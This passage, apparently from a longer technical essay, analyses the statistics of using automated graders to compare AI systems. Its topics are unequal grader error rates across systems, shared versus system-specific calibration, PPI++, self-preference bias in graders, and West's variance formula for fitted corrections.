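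Agreement with Chatbot Arena can't settle this, because Arena's voters like long answers too. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials, which could vary length while holding content fixed. Human labels can also help, as they did in Arawjo's plain-writing example, if the labellers judge the quality the evaluator cares about.

Evaluators can include such labels in the joint model, as in the maximum-likelihood fit that matches the precision of PPI++. The labels then anchor the scale, and the grades make the estimates more precise.

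When the human labels also vary, the evaluator must decide whether the AI system may influence the standard used to judge it. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compares several answers. One of its models describes the human readers without using the AI's output, so the AI cannot shift the standard towards its own judgements. Another fits the AI and the readers together. The study then checks whether its conclusions hold under other defensible assumptions, which is a sensible precaution whenever the data cannot be used to decide between them.

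## Whether the grader errs equally on the systems compared

A test on raw grades can be a valid test of whether two systems differ if the grader has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on both. Two equally harmful systems then have equal expected raw scores, so the test has the intended false-positive rate. An evaluator who uses one calibration set for both systems relies on the same condition, and much of the disagreement about corrections is about how often it holds.

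If it fails, two systems with the same true rate θ have different expected raw scores. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the grader's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B. The raw-score formula then gives

pA − pB = θΔq1 − (1 − θ)Δq0.

Suppose systems A and B each give harmful answers 10% of the time. The grader catches 80% of the harmful answers from either system, but it wrongly flags 10% of A's harmless answers and only 5% of B's (specificities of 0.90 and 0.95). The expected raw scores are then 17% for A and 12.5% for B. This spurious 4.5-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors with 1,000 requests per system and about 9 with 10,000.

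Specificity matters most when the behaviour is rare, because the formula weights it by 1 − θ. At a true rate of 10%, a 5-point difference in specificity creates a gap of 4.5 points, while a 5-point difference in sensitivity creates a gap of 0.5 points. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people chose the label "harmful" in 146 of 5,000 labelling decisions about system responses, or 2.9%. The grader missed 76 of these and wrongly flagged 233 of the others, so its specificity was about 95%. If specificity differed by 3 points between two systems, the spurious gap would be about as large as the true rate.

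When the true rates differ, the spurious gap adds to a true difference that the grader has already shrunk:

pA − pB = J_B(θA − θB) + θAΔq1 − (1 − θA)Δq0,

where J_B is Youden's J on B's answers. If B's true rate were 15% instead of 10%, its expected raw score would be 16.25%. A would still look slightly worse, although B gives half as many harmful answers again.

### Fiedler's two diagnostics

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. J should be large enough on each system's answers to give stable estimates, and ΔJ, the difference between the two Js, should be small relative to its uncertainty.

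A mismatch does more damage under shared calibration than in raw grades. If an evaluator corrects A's score with error rates measured on B, the bias in a large calibration set is

[θAΔq1 − (1 − θA)Δq0] / J_B.

This is the spurious gap divided by J. In the example above, J_B is 0.75, so the correction turns a gap of 4.5 points into 6. If J were 0.3, the same raw gap would become 15 points.

Fiedler simulated comparisons with a true gap of 5 points. In one set, ΔJ stayed at 0.05 while J varied. Even at moderate J, the shared correction's intervals contained the true gap too rarely, and coverage fell further as the grader got worse. In the other set, J was 0.3 on one system and rose steadily on the other. Once ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than raw grades. PPI++ kept its coverage in both sets.

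The simulated graders always had equal sensitivity and specificity, so both were higher on the same system and their effects on the raw gap partly cancelled. With real graders, the effects may not cancel. Suppose a grader flags A's answers more readily, so that its sensitivity is 5 points higher on A and its specificity 5 points lower. ΔJ, the sum of the two differences, is zero, but the raw gap between two systems with the same true rate is 5 points, whatever that rate is. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler asks them to report both, but treats ΔJ as the main warning sign.

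### Two language models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler's case study compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, the pair whose raw biology grades put the wrong system ahead. The graders saw each question and the system's reasoning, but not the final answer letter, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A positive is now a correct answer, so higher scores are better.

Calibration used a random third of the questions. The shared correction used true labels only for Qwen's answers to those questions, to mimic a developer who has labels for an existing system but not for its challenger. The table shows the estimated gap, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The last two columns use labels for both systems.

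| Subject and grader | True gap | Shared correction | System-specific Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |
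| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) |

In biology, the shared correction increased the error in the estimated gap, and its intervals excluded every gap in Gemma's favour, including the true one. The diagnostics clearly indicated a problem. ΔJ was −0.29 with Mistral Large (−0.46 to −0.13) and −0.35 with Gemma 4 31B (−0.51 to −0.19). Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Because most answers were correct, sensitivity had the largest effect. The shared correction put Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, but the true figure was 76.6%. The bias formula accounts for about 46 points of that 52-point error.

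Mathematics is more worrying in one respect, because ΔJ did not reveal the problem. Its interval included zero with both graders, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two systems were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the grader, checking the separate rates would have helped, since its sensitivity was 6.0 points lower on Gemma 3's answers (2.1 to 9.9). With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, neither rate differed clearly between the systems. Its estimated sensitivity was 4.1 points lower on Gemma 3's answers, and although the interval just included zero, a difference of that size is enough to bias the corrected gap by about 5 points.

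Fiedler's results for engineering questions show the weakness of ΔJ most clearly. Mistral Large's specificity was 15.9 points lower on Gemma's answers, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. These differences partly cancel in ΔJ, whose interval included zero, but they add together in the raw gap because both raise Gemma's raw score. The true gap was 1.2 points, while the raw grades put it at 9.3 and the shared correction at 20.8 (12.2 to 31.9).

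In law, by contrast, Mistral Large's raw gap of 2.5 points nearly matched the true gap of 2.6, but only by luck. The grader overstated both systems' accuracy by about 39 points, and its J was below 0.2 for each, so equal error rates would have shrunk the gap to less than half a point.

PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen in biology, but three of its four intervals missed the true gap of 4.8 points on the test questions (Fiedler also ran it with half as many labels). The calibration questions probably explain the misses. The published error rates match 193 correct answers from Gemma and 163 from Qwen on the 239 calibration questions, a gap of 12.6 points. J was so low for Gemma that PPI++ gave the grades of its answers almost no weight, and Gemma's estimate stayed at the labelled average of about 81%. The grades of Qwen's answers were more informative and lowered its estimate from 68.2%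 to 66.5%, which widened the gap further.

Fiedler concludes that PPI++ has coverage problems when the grader is this poor. But all four intervals depend on the same random split, so they are closer to one unlucky draw than to several independent failures. Any method that uses a random sample of labels will sometimes get an unrepresentative sample. A better grader would have helped by showing that Gemma did unusually well on the labelled questions.

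### Safety graders measured on different systems

MMLU-Pro isn't a safety test. The most direct evidence on how a safety grader treats different commercial systems comes from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study of safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI. Five experts labelled 600 answers from four systems according to whether they gave usable help with a harmful request. The grader's errors were:

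| System | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | No harmful answers |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | No harmful answers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

These figures are compatible with equal error rates, and the grader's results look very similar for Gemini and Grok, the two systems with enough harmful answers to compare. But the sample is too small to establish equality. A 95% interval for the difference in the grader's sensitivity on those two systems would extend about 11 points either side of the estimate, and the other two systems have too few labelled harmful answers to estimate sensitivity. The experts initially marked five GPT-5.5 answers as harmful, all of which the grader had missed, then reclassified all five in a second, blind review. That review covered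 only answers on which the grader and labeller disagreed, so it could lower the measured error rates but hardly raise them.

The evidence is less reassuring for older graders and smaller systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety graders with human labels on the outputs of four open-weight systems. When harmful requests were put plainly, one grader correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. The sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, but people labelled only those that another grader had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The results are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a whole test, though they suggest that hard cases are harder to grade for some systems than for others.

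A grader can make more errors on one system than on another even if its errors depend only on the content of what it grades. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) analyses this case. If long outputs are harder to grade, a system that writes more of them will be misgraded more often. The effect can be large for AI agents, which carry out tasks through many steps. In an earlier analysis that the paper cites, three graders recognised between 84% and 88% of successes among the shortest third of web-browsing runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents left errors of between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone is the cause.

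In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, using a single pair of error rates, known exactly for the calibration runs, never recovered the agents' correct order in 250 attempts. Human labels on a random sample of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points.

An evaluator could try to keep shared calibration by sorting outputs into groups and correcting each group separately, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Ameur and colleagues tested this with 48 groups defined by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs under test fell into groups with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of runs and using the grades as a supplement kept the error at about 2 points. Repeated grading does not solve the problem in general either, because taking the majority of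 several attempts makes the grader even more likely to be wrong on outputs that it already gets wrong more than half the time.

Error rates can also change greatly between a calibration set and the benchmark itself. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight systems withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. On 859 human-labelled responses, the grader missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses. If those rates applied to the benchmark, the grader would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of responses, even from perfectly safe systems. Yet on average it flagged only 11.1% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.7% of responses to jailbreaks. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give impossible violation rates of −59% and −42%.

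The most likely explanation is that the labelled responses were much harder to grade than typical ones. If the grader's specificity varies that much with the kind of response, it could easily differ between a system that refuses in one sentence and one that gives a long, cautious answer. Maple and colleagues accept that comparing systems with a common reference removes only shared errors, and that other errors may vary with response length and format.

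A grader can have good overall accuracy and still err more on some systems than on others. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) compared six prompts instead of six systems, but the same arithmetic applies. It measured how often language models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Across 288 responses, the automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916, which combines its sensitivity with the share of its flags that are right. But its rate of false flags ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another.

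Crayton then examined 300 matched cases and found that the scorer overstated one difference between prompts by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8). Correcting for this reduced the difference from 9.3 points to 2.3, with an interval that included zero. Two other differences kept their direction. The reference labels came from a second language model, so these results measure disagreement between two automatic raters rather than error against human judgement.

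Error rates pooled across systems can mislead developers even when they come from checks against human labels. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that process audio, compared its grader with 500 human labels. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe outputs and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* infers that its measured safety gain is, if anything, an underestimate. That follows if the grader wrongly flags safe outputs at the same rate with and without the safeguard. But if the safeguard produces more plain refusals, which are easier to grade, the measured gain could be too large.

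Results that look like unequal treatment can come from a grader that is more lenient with both systems. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), one grader found 252 cases where a base system's answer was unsafe and a safety-trained version's was safe. A second grader agreed that the trained version's answer was safe in 98% of these cases, but agreed about both answers in only 58%, apparently because it had a higher threshold for calling the base system's answers unsafe. However, of the 62 answers from the trained system that the first grader had called unsafe, the second grader also confirmed only 36 (58%), so it may have been more lenient with both systems.

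Large errors can also leave a comparison mostly intact. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that people checked 500 answers a grader had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. Relabelling the doubtful cases across 26 models reduced the average effect under study from 7.3 points to 6.2, and the number of models showing it from 21 to 19. Whether graders agree can also depend on the outcome being graded. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two graders from different model families and found that they gave similar measurements of over-refusal but substantially different ones of compliance with harmful requests.

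### Graders that favour their own or related models

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) and much other research call self-bias "self-preference bias". A grader that is lenient with its own answers accepts more of both the good and the bad ones, so ΔJ can miss this kind of difference.

A grader's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *UDA* (2025) compared graders' ratings of their own answers with those from other graders. On the ArenaHard benchmark, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some graders underrated themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found a positive bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two weaker Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low.

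The evidence that graders favor related models is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every grader it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. Among models based on Qwen, 9 of 12 pairings showed a preference for a relative. If the pairings were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, nine or more would show this preference about 7% of the time. *Play Favorites* found no family bias in Llama or Mistral models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies family bias with graders that never score their own outputs, which separates it from self-preference. The paper stresses that evaluators must still adjust for real differences in quality.

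Fiedler's biology results show the opposite of family preference, with Gemma 4 31B accepting 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3, a model from its own family. Because the direction of the bias varies so much, an evaluator can't correct for favouritism by subtracting a standard amount. Maple and colleagues didn't test any of the models used in their grader, which prevents self-preference, but the grader may still favour related models or familiar styles.

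### Checking a particular pair of systems

To find out whether a grader errs equally on two systems, an evaluator needs human labels on random samples of both systems' answers, preferably to the same requests. The labellers shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, and each should label the same share of both systems' answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 responses as harmful and a second marked 103 of the same responses. If one had labelled only system A's answers and the other only system B's, the difference between annotators alone could have created a gap of 5.5 percentage points in the systems' harm rates.

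The evaluator can then calculate intervals for ΔJ and for the differences in sensitivity and specificity. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero is strong evidence against using a shared calibration, but one that includes zero does not prove that the error rates are equal. In the opening example, specificity was 0.90 on A and 0.95 on B. With 200 labelled harmless answers from each system, the interval for this difference would include zero about half the time, even though the spurious gap remains 4.5 points. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 430 labelled harmless answers per system.

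If 10% of answers are harmful, a random sample with 430 harmless answers would contain only about 48 harmful ones. The interval for the difference in sensitivity would then extend about 16 points either way, and the interval for ΔJ would be at least as wide. However, a 16-point difference in sensitivity would shift the raw gap by only 1.6 points. When harmful answers are rare, the uncertainty in ΔJ therefore comes mainly from sensitivity, which affects the raw gap less than specificity does.

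It is more useful to estimate the distortion directly. Crayton shows that the error in a measured difference is b_A − b_B, where

b = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

is the share of all answers that the grader wrongly flags minus the share that it wrongly passes. On labelled answers, b is simply the average grade minus the average human label. In the example, b is 7 points for A and 2.5 for B, which gives the spurious gap of 4.5. (When the true rates differ, b_A − b_B also includes the shrinkage caused by J.) If the grader's mistakes on the two systems are independent, detecting this distortion 80% of the time would take labels on both systems' answers to about 650 requests.

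An evaluator can claim that the errors are equal enough only if the whole interval for b_A − b_B lies within a margin that would leave the conclusion unchanged. With the same labels, the evaluator could instead use PPI++, which does not assume equal errors. Shared calibration therefore saves work only if the evaluator trusts the result to hold for later systems. Fiedler suggests that evaluators can share calibration in later evaluations once they have established that a grader is stable across a particular set of systems. But a new version of a system may write longer answers or refuse in a different style, and the old labels would be evidence about a different kind of answer.

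## When error in a fitted component changes the result

Even if a grader errs equally on two systems, the evaluator can only estimate the grader's error rates, and a different calibration set would have given a different estimate. This uncertainty dominates some results and barely affects others. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, derived the general formula for economic forecasts. The formula also applies to a correction that an evaluator fits to a grader.

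### West's variance formula

Suppose a forecaster fits a model's parameters to R observations, forecasts P more, and averages some measure f, such as the squared forecast error, over those P forecasts to get f̄. If the forecaster knew the true parameters, the only uncertainty in f̄ would come from the choice of test observations. The variance of f̄ would then be S_ff/P, where S_ff is the variance of f, adjusted for any correlation between periods. The Diebold–Mariano test accounts only for this source of uncertainty.

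Fitting the parameters adds uncertainty. West proved that in large samples f̄ approximately follows a normal distribution with variance Ω/P, where

Ω = S_ff + λ_fh(FBS′_fh + S_fhB′F′) + λ_hh·FBS_hhB′F′.

With a single parameter, every symbol is an ordinary number. With several, F, B and the S terms are vectors or matrices, and the prime swaps rows and columns. They have the following meanings:

- **F** is how much the expected value of f changes when a parameter changes slightly.
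- **S_hh** is the variance of h, the pull that each fitting observation exerts on the parameters. In a regression, h is the forecast error times the predictor, and least squares chooses the parameters at which these pulls balance.
- **B** converts an imbalance in the pulls into an error in the parameters.
- **S_fh** is the covariance between f and h. It is large if the surprises that distort the fit also affect the test measure.
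- **λ_fh** and **λ_hh** are weights that depend on the split ratio P/R and on how often the forecaster refits the model.

The last term is therefore the error in the parameters, passed on to the result through F. The middle term is the overlap between that error and the ordinary noise in the test sample. Clark and McCracken give formulas for the weights under three ways of fitting, which produce these values:

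| Fitting scheme | λ_fh, P/R = 1 | λ_hh, P/R = 1 | λ_fh, P/R = 7 | λ_hh, P/R = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Refit on all data so far | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Refit on the latest R observations | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

When the forecaster keeps refitting, λ_hh never exceeds 2, however long the test period. When the forecaster fits once, λ_hh equals π, the limit of P/R, and can grow indefinitely. Evaluators who calibrate a grader once and then grade everything are in this position. Their λ_fh is zero because chance errors in the calibration set tell us nothing about chance errors in a separate test set. Dividing Ω by P then gives

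Var(f̄) ≈ S_ff/P + FVF′/R,

where V = BS_hhB′ and V/R is the variance of the fitted parameters. More test data reduce the first part, but only more fitting data reduce the second.

An analyst can estimate every term from the data. Clark and McCracken use the actual ratio P/R for the weights, estimate F by averaging the derivative of f over the test observations, and estimate B from the curvature of the loss function used in fitting.

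### Three cases in which fitting error drops out

Sometimes Ω equals S_ff, and the ordinary error bar is correct even though the parameters are only estimates.

When a forecaster fits parameters to far more data than the test contains, so that P/R (the ratio of test data to fitting data) is close to zero, the parameters are accurate enough to treat as known, as Yock Chong and David Hendry pointed out in 1986. AI evaluators usually have more test data than fitting data, because grades are cheap and human labels are expensive.

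Error in the fitted parameters also has little effect when F, the rate at which the expected result changes with the parameters, is zero. The usual example is a model that the forecaster both fits and judges by squared error. Least squares picks the parameters with the lowest average squared error, and small changes to the parameters around that minimum hardly change the average.

The fitted weight λ in PPI++ also has F = 0. When people label a random sample, the difference that λ multiplies has an expected value of zero, so a poor estimate of λ doesn't systematically raise or lower the result.

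The last two terms of the formula can cancel. Suppose a forecaster keeps refitting a model with an intercept on all the data so far and tests whether the average forecast error is zero. An unexpectedly high value makes the current forecast too low, but it also raises the fitted intercept, so later forecasts tend to be too high. These effects offset each other over the whole test period, and the variance is the same as if the forecaster had known the parameters. If an evaluator calibrates only once, the middle term is zero, so it cannot offset the last term.

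### Simulations of ignored fitting error

West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, simulated the consequences of ignoring fitting error. They generated 5,000 artificial series in which each value was half the previous one plus random noise. They then fitted a forecasting model to R values and tested whether its average error over the next P forecasts differed from zero. The true average error was zero, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. With a model fitted once, the false-positive rates were:

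| Test observations (P) | Fitting observations (R) | P/R | Ignoring fitting error | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.25 | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| 175 | 25 | 7 | 52.3% | 9.9% |

For this test, fitting error multiplies the variance by 1 + P/R. When P/R is 7, the true standard error is therefore about 2.8 times the one ordinary software computes. A normal approximation using the true standard error predicts 49% false positives, close to the 52.3% in the simulation. The adjusted test still rejected too often in that case, probably because 25 observations are too few for a large-sample formula.

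The other schemes gave quite different results. When the model was refitted on all the data so far, the unadjusted test had a false-positive rate of 4.6% to 5.7%, as expected from the cancellation argument. When the model was refitted on only the latest R observations, ignoring fitting error made the test too cautious. With 50 forecasts and a window of 25, the unadjusted test rejected only 0.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% after adjustment.

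The adjustment can also make a test worse. West and McCracken tested whether forecast errors were related to the forecasts themselves, again with 50 forecasts and a window of 25. The adjusted test rejected 43% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary test. With 800 forecasts and a window of 400, the adjusted test rejected 6.9% of the time. The formula is a good guide to whether fitting error matters, but it doesn't guarantee accurate tests in small samples.

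### One system's corrected rate

The following calculation applies West's formula to the running example, and its figures do not come from a published study. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 and grades 1,000 answers from each system. The calibration set contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, half as many as before.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has two fitted parameters, sensitivity and specificity. A small change in specificity changes the corrected rate by (1 − θ)/J times as much. For a small change in sensitivity, the multiplier is −θ/J. For system A, with a true rate of 10% and J = 0.7, the multipliers are 1.29 for specificity and −0.14 for sensitivity.

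With 100 answers of each kind, specificity has a standard error of 3 points and sensitivity one of 4 points. After multiplication, they contribute 3.86 and 0.57 points to the uncertainty in A's corrected rate. The test set contributes another 1.70 points. The total standard error is

√(1.70² + 3.86² + 0.57²) ≈ 4.25 points.

Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the same answer, because it is West's formula for a correction fitted once.

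An evaluator who treated the estimated error rates as exact would report a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval of ±3.3 points. The correct interval is ±8.3 points. Under the normal approximation, the narrower interval would contain the true rate only about 57% of the time. Grading 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would reduce this to about 21%, because the reported interval would shrink while most of the real uncertainty remained.

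Relying on a small P/R would make the grader pointless here. To keep calibration error from widening A's interval by more than 5%, the evaluator would need about 10,300 calibration labels, split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. Having people label all 1,000 test answers would take far fewer labels.

### The difference between two systems

Under shared calibration, most of this error cancels when the evaluator compares A and B, and West's formula shows how much remains. The estimated difference is (p̂A − p̂B)/Ĵ, where hats again mark estimates. A small error in either sensitivity or specificity changes it by

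−(θA − θB)/J

times as much. When the systems are equally harmful, this is zero. F is then zero, and calibration error does not affect a test of whether the systems differ. An error in J rescales the estimated difference, but rescaling a difference of zero still gives zero.

When the true gap is 5 points, F is small but not zero. An error of 3 points in specificity changes the estimated gap by only about 0.2 points. The next table compares the shared correction with one that uses a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled answers for each system. The comparison treats the two systems' test answers as independent.

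| Estimate | Standard error, ignoring calibration | Standard error, including calibration | Coverage of a 95% interval that ignores calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A's rate | 1.7 points | 4.25 points | 57% |
| A–B gap, shared calibration | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 95% |
| A–B gap, system-specific calibration | 2.5 points | 6.0 points | 59% |

The same 200 labels can be enough to compare the two systems even when they are too few to estimate either system's rate. Calibration accounts for 84% of the variance of A's corrected rate, but only 2% of the variance of the gap between the two rates when the systems share calibration. The benefit of sharing calibration shrinks as the gap grows. If B's true rate were 40%, the standard error of the gap would be 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly.

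Error in other shared corrections can matter even when the two systems are equally good. In the earlier length example, error in the length coefficient still matters because A's answers are longer. Suppose the true length effect is 0.3 in log-odds and the systems would tie at equal length. If the evaluator estimates the effect from separate data with a standard error of 0.1, a test on 1,000 comparisons that treats the estimate as exact would falsely detect a difference about 29% of the time.

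### Precision and protection from unequal errors

System-specific calibration makes the interval for the gap more than twice as wide. With shared calibration, the interval for the 5-point gap runs from about 0.1 to 9.9 points, and a test would detect the gap about half the time. With system-specific calibration, the interval runs from about −6.7 to 16.7 points, and a test would detect the gap only 13% of the time. Reducing the system-specific standard error from 6.0 to 3.0 points would take about 1,050 harmful and 1,050 harmless labelled answers for each system.

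The wider interval from system-specific calibration protects against unequal grader error rates. Suppose both systems have a true rate of 10%, but the grader's specificity is 0.90 on A and 0.87 on B. If the evaluator measures the grader's error rates on A and uses them for both systems, the estimated gap is biased by 3.9 points. The estimate's typical error, which combines bias and random variation, is about 4.6 points. Calibrating on each system separately removes this bias but raises the typical error to 6.5 points.

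The shared estimate is therefore closer to the truth on average, even though its main assumption is false. But with shared calibration, the evaluator would report a difference between these equally harmful systems about 34% of the time, compared with roughly 5% with system-specific calibration. With 10,000 test answers per system, shared calibration would produce a false difference almost every time. A small mismatch in error rates may be acceptable for a rough estimate, but not for a claim that one system is safer.

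Fiedler's mathematics results show the same trade-off with real data. The shared intervals missed the true gap, while the system-specific intervals contained it but were about 1.6 to 2 times as wide.

Much of the precision lost by guarding against unequal error rates is due to the Rogan–Gladen formula, however. In the earlier PPI++ example, people labelled both systems' answers to 200 randomly chosen requests, which also takes 400 labels. The standard error of the gap was 2.3 points, about what the shared correction would give if it also accounted for the pairing. PPI++ achieves this without assuming equal error rates, but it needs new labels for every new system.

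### Resampling both sets

Evaluators can avoid deriving a variance formula by using the bootstrap, but the resampling has to reproduce every source of uncertainty. Fiedler resamples the calibration and test items separately, and keeps paired items together when comparing systems. For A and B with a shared calibration set, each round would work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 test requests at random with replacement, and keep both systems' grades for each request drawn.
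2. Draw 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration answers with replacement. (If the original calibration set was a random sample with no fixed number of each kind, resample it as a whole.)
3. Recalculate sensitivity, specificity and both raw scores.
4. Apply the correction and record the difference between the systems.

After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval. Because the first step pairs the two systems' results, the interval is narrower if the systems tend to fail on the same requests.

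If the evaluator skipped the second step and kept the calibration estimates fixed, the bootstrap would reproduce the incorrect standard error of 1.7 points for A's rate. Adding rounds would not help, because every round would treat the error rates as known.

With shared calibration, each bootstrap round must apply the same resampled error rates to both systems. If the evaluator drew one calibration resample for A and another for B, the shared errors would no longer cancel. The estimated standard error of the gap would be about 6 points instead of 2.5, making the interval too wide. With system-specific calibration, separate draws are correct unless people labelled both systems' answers to the same requests. In that case, the evaluator should resample the requests and keep each pair of labelled answers together.

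*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds a calibration variance to the usual variance. It estimates the calibration variance with a jackknife, which repeatedly leaves out part of the labelled data and refits the correction. It also recommends reporting calibration's share of the total variance, so readers can see whether more human labels or more test answers would narrow the interval. For simple averages of calibrated grades, it recommends a bootstrap, which achieved about 95% coverage when combined with a bias-corrected estimate.

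The bootstrap can only reproduce variation present in the data, so a grader that makes no errors on a small calibration set will also make none in any resample. Resampling also cannot correct a bias that is the same in every resample, such as one caused by a calibration set that doesn't represent the test answers.

A weak grader causes a different problem. When Mistral Large graded Gemma's biology answers, Fiedler's 95% interval for J ran from −0.06 to 0.25. Some resamples therefore divided by a J near or below zero, and the corrected accuracy could land almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The resulting bootstrap interval is very wide, which at least makes the problem visible. West's formula would also be unreliable here, because it assumes that the result changes roughly linearly with the parameters over their plausible range.

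Fiedler asks evaluators to state which kinds of randomness an interval covers. An interval might include variation from the test items and calibration labels but not from repeated runs of the grader. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether an interval is narrow because the data are good or because it leaves out a source of error.

### Large neural graders

West's theorem applies to smooth functions of the fitted parameters. It assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and that each parameter estimate converges to a single true value with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√R. Ω must also be positive, and it is not in some comparisons where one model contains the other. Sensitivity and specificity meet these conditions as long as J is well above zero, but the billions of parameters inside a language-model grader do not.

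Smoothness is the less serious obstacle. A small change in a grader's parameters flips a few yes-or-no labels and leaves the rest unchanged, so individual labels don't change smoothly. But Clark and McCracken note that later work by McCracken requires only the expected value of the measure to be smooth, and the expected share of flagged answers can change smoothly.

The number of parameters is a greater difficulty. Many different settings of a neural network produce the same outputs, so the parameters have no single true value to approach. Training often stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and an evaluator who uses a commercial grader cannot access its training data. F and B therefore have no usable estimates.

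This doesn't matter if the evaluator freezes the grader before collecting the calibration labels. Any errors from training then appear as wrong labels, and the calibration set measures how often they occur. The fitted component is then the correction, which has two parameters, and West's formula applies to it. The problem returns if the evaluator trains a grader or a detailed correction for the evaluation itself and wants the error bar to include the uncertainty from that training. For example, correcting 48 groups of outputs separately would mean estimating 96 error rates.

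*Inference About Predictive Ability When There Are Many Predictors* (Anatolyev, 2007) examines what happens as the number of parameters grows with the data. If F is not zero, the variance increases much as West's formula predicts, provided that R is large enough relative to the number of parameters. If F is zero, a bias appears that is absent from West's result. Because the loss curve is flat at its minimum, each parameter's error raises the loss only slightly, but with many parameters these increases add up.

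In a simple regression example, fitting m predictors to R observations raises the expected squared forecast error by about m/R of the noise variance. Suppose a forecaster fits 40 predictors to 1,000 observations and uses another 1,000 to test whether the squared error equals the true noise variance. The bias would be 4% of that variance and the standard error 4.5%, so a test at the 5% level would reject about 15% of the time even though the model is correct. Anatolyev corrects for this by estimating the bias and subtracting it.

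*Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (Escanciano and Parra, 2024) studies the lasso, a regression method that can handle more predictors than observations by setting many coefficients to zero. It finds that the ordinary error bar is valid if F is zero and the lasso also learns quickly enough, which typically requires that only a few predictors matter much. If the lasso learns more slowly, the extra loss from fitting shrinks only at about the rate 1/√R, where R is the size of the fitting set. The test's own noise shrinks at the same rate if the test set size P grows in step with R, so collecting more of both kinds of data doesn't make the fitting error negligible. The paper recommends a test set that is small relative to the fitting set.

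They also warn against fitting a model with one loss and judging it with another, because F is then usually not zero. AI evaluations often have this mismatch. A developer may train a grader to predict individual labels as accurately as possible, then use it to estimate the difference between two systems' averages. That training isn't designed to make the grader's errors cancel in the difference.

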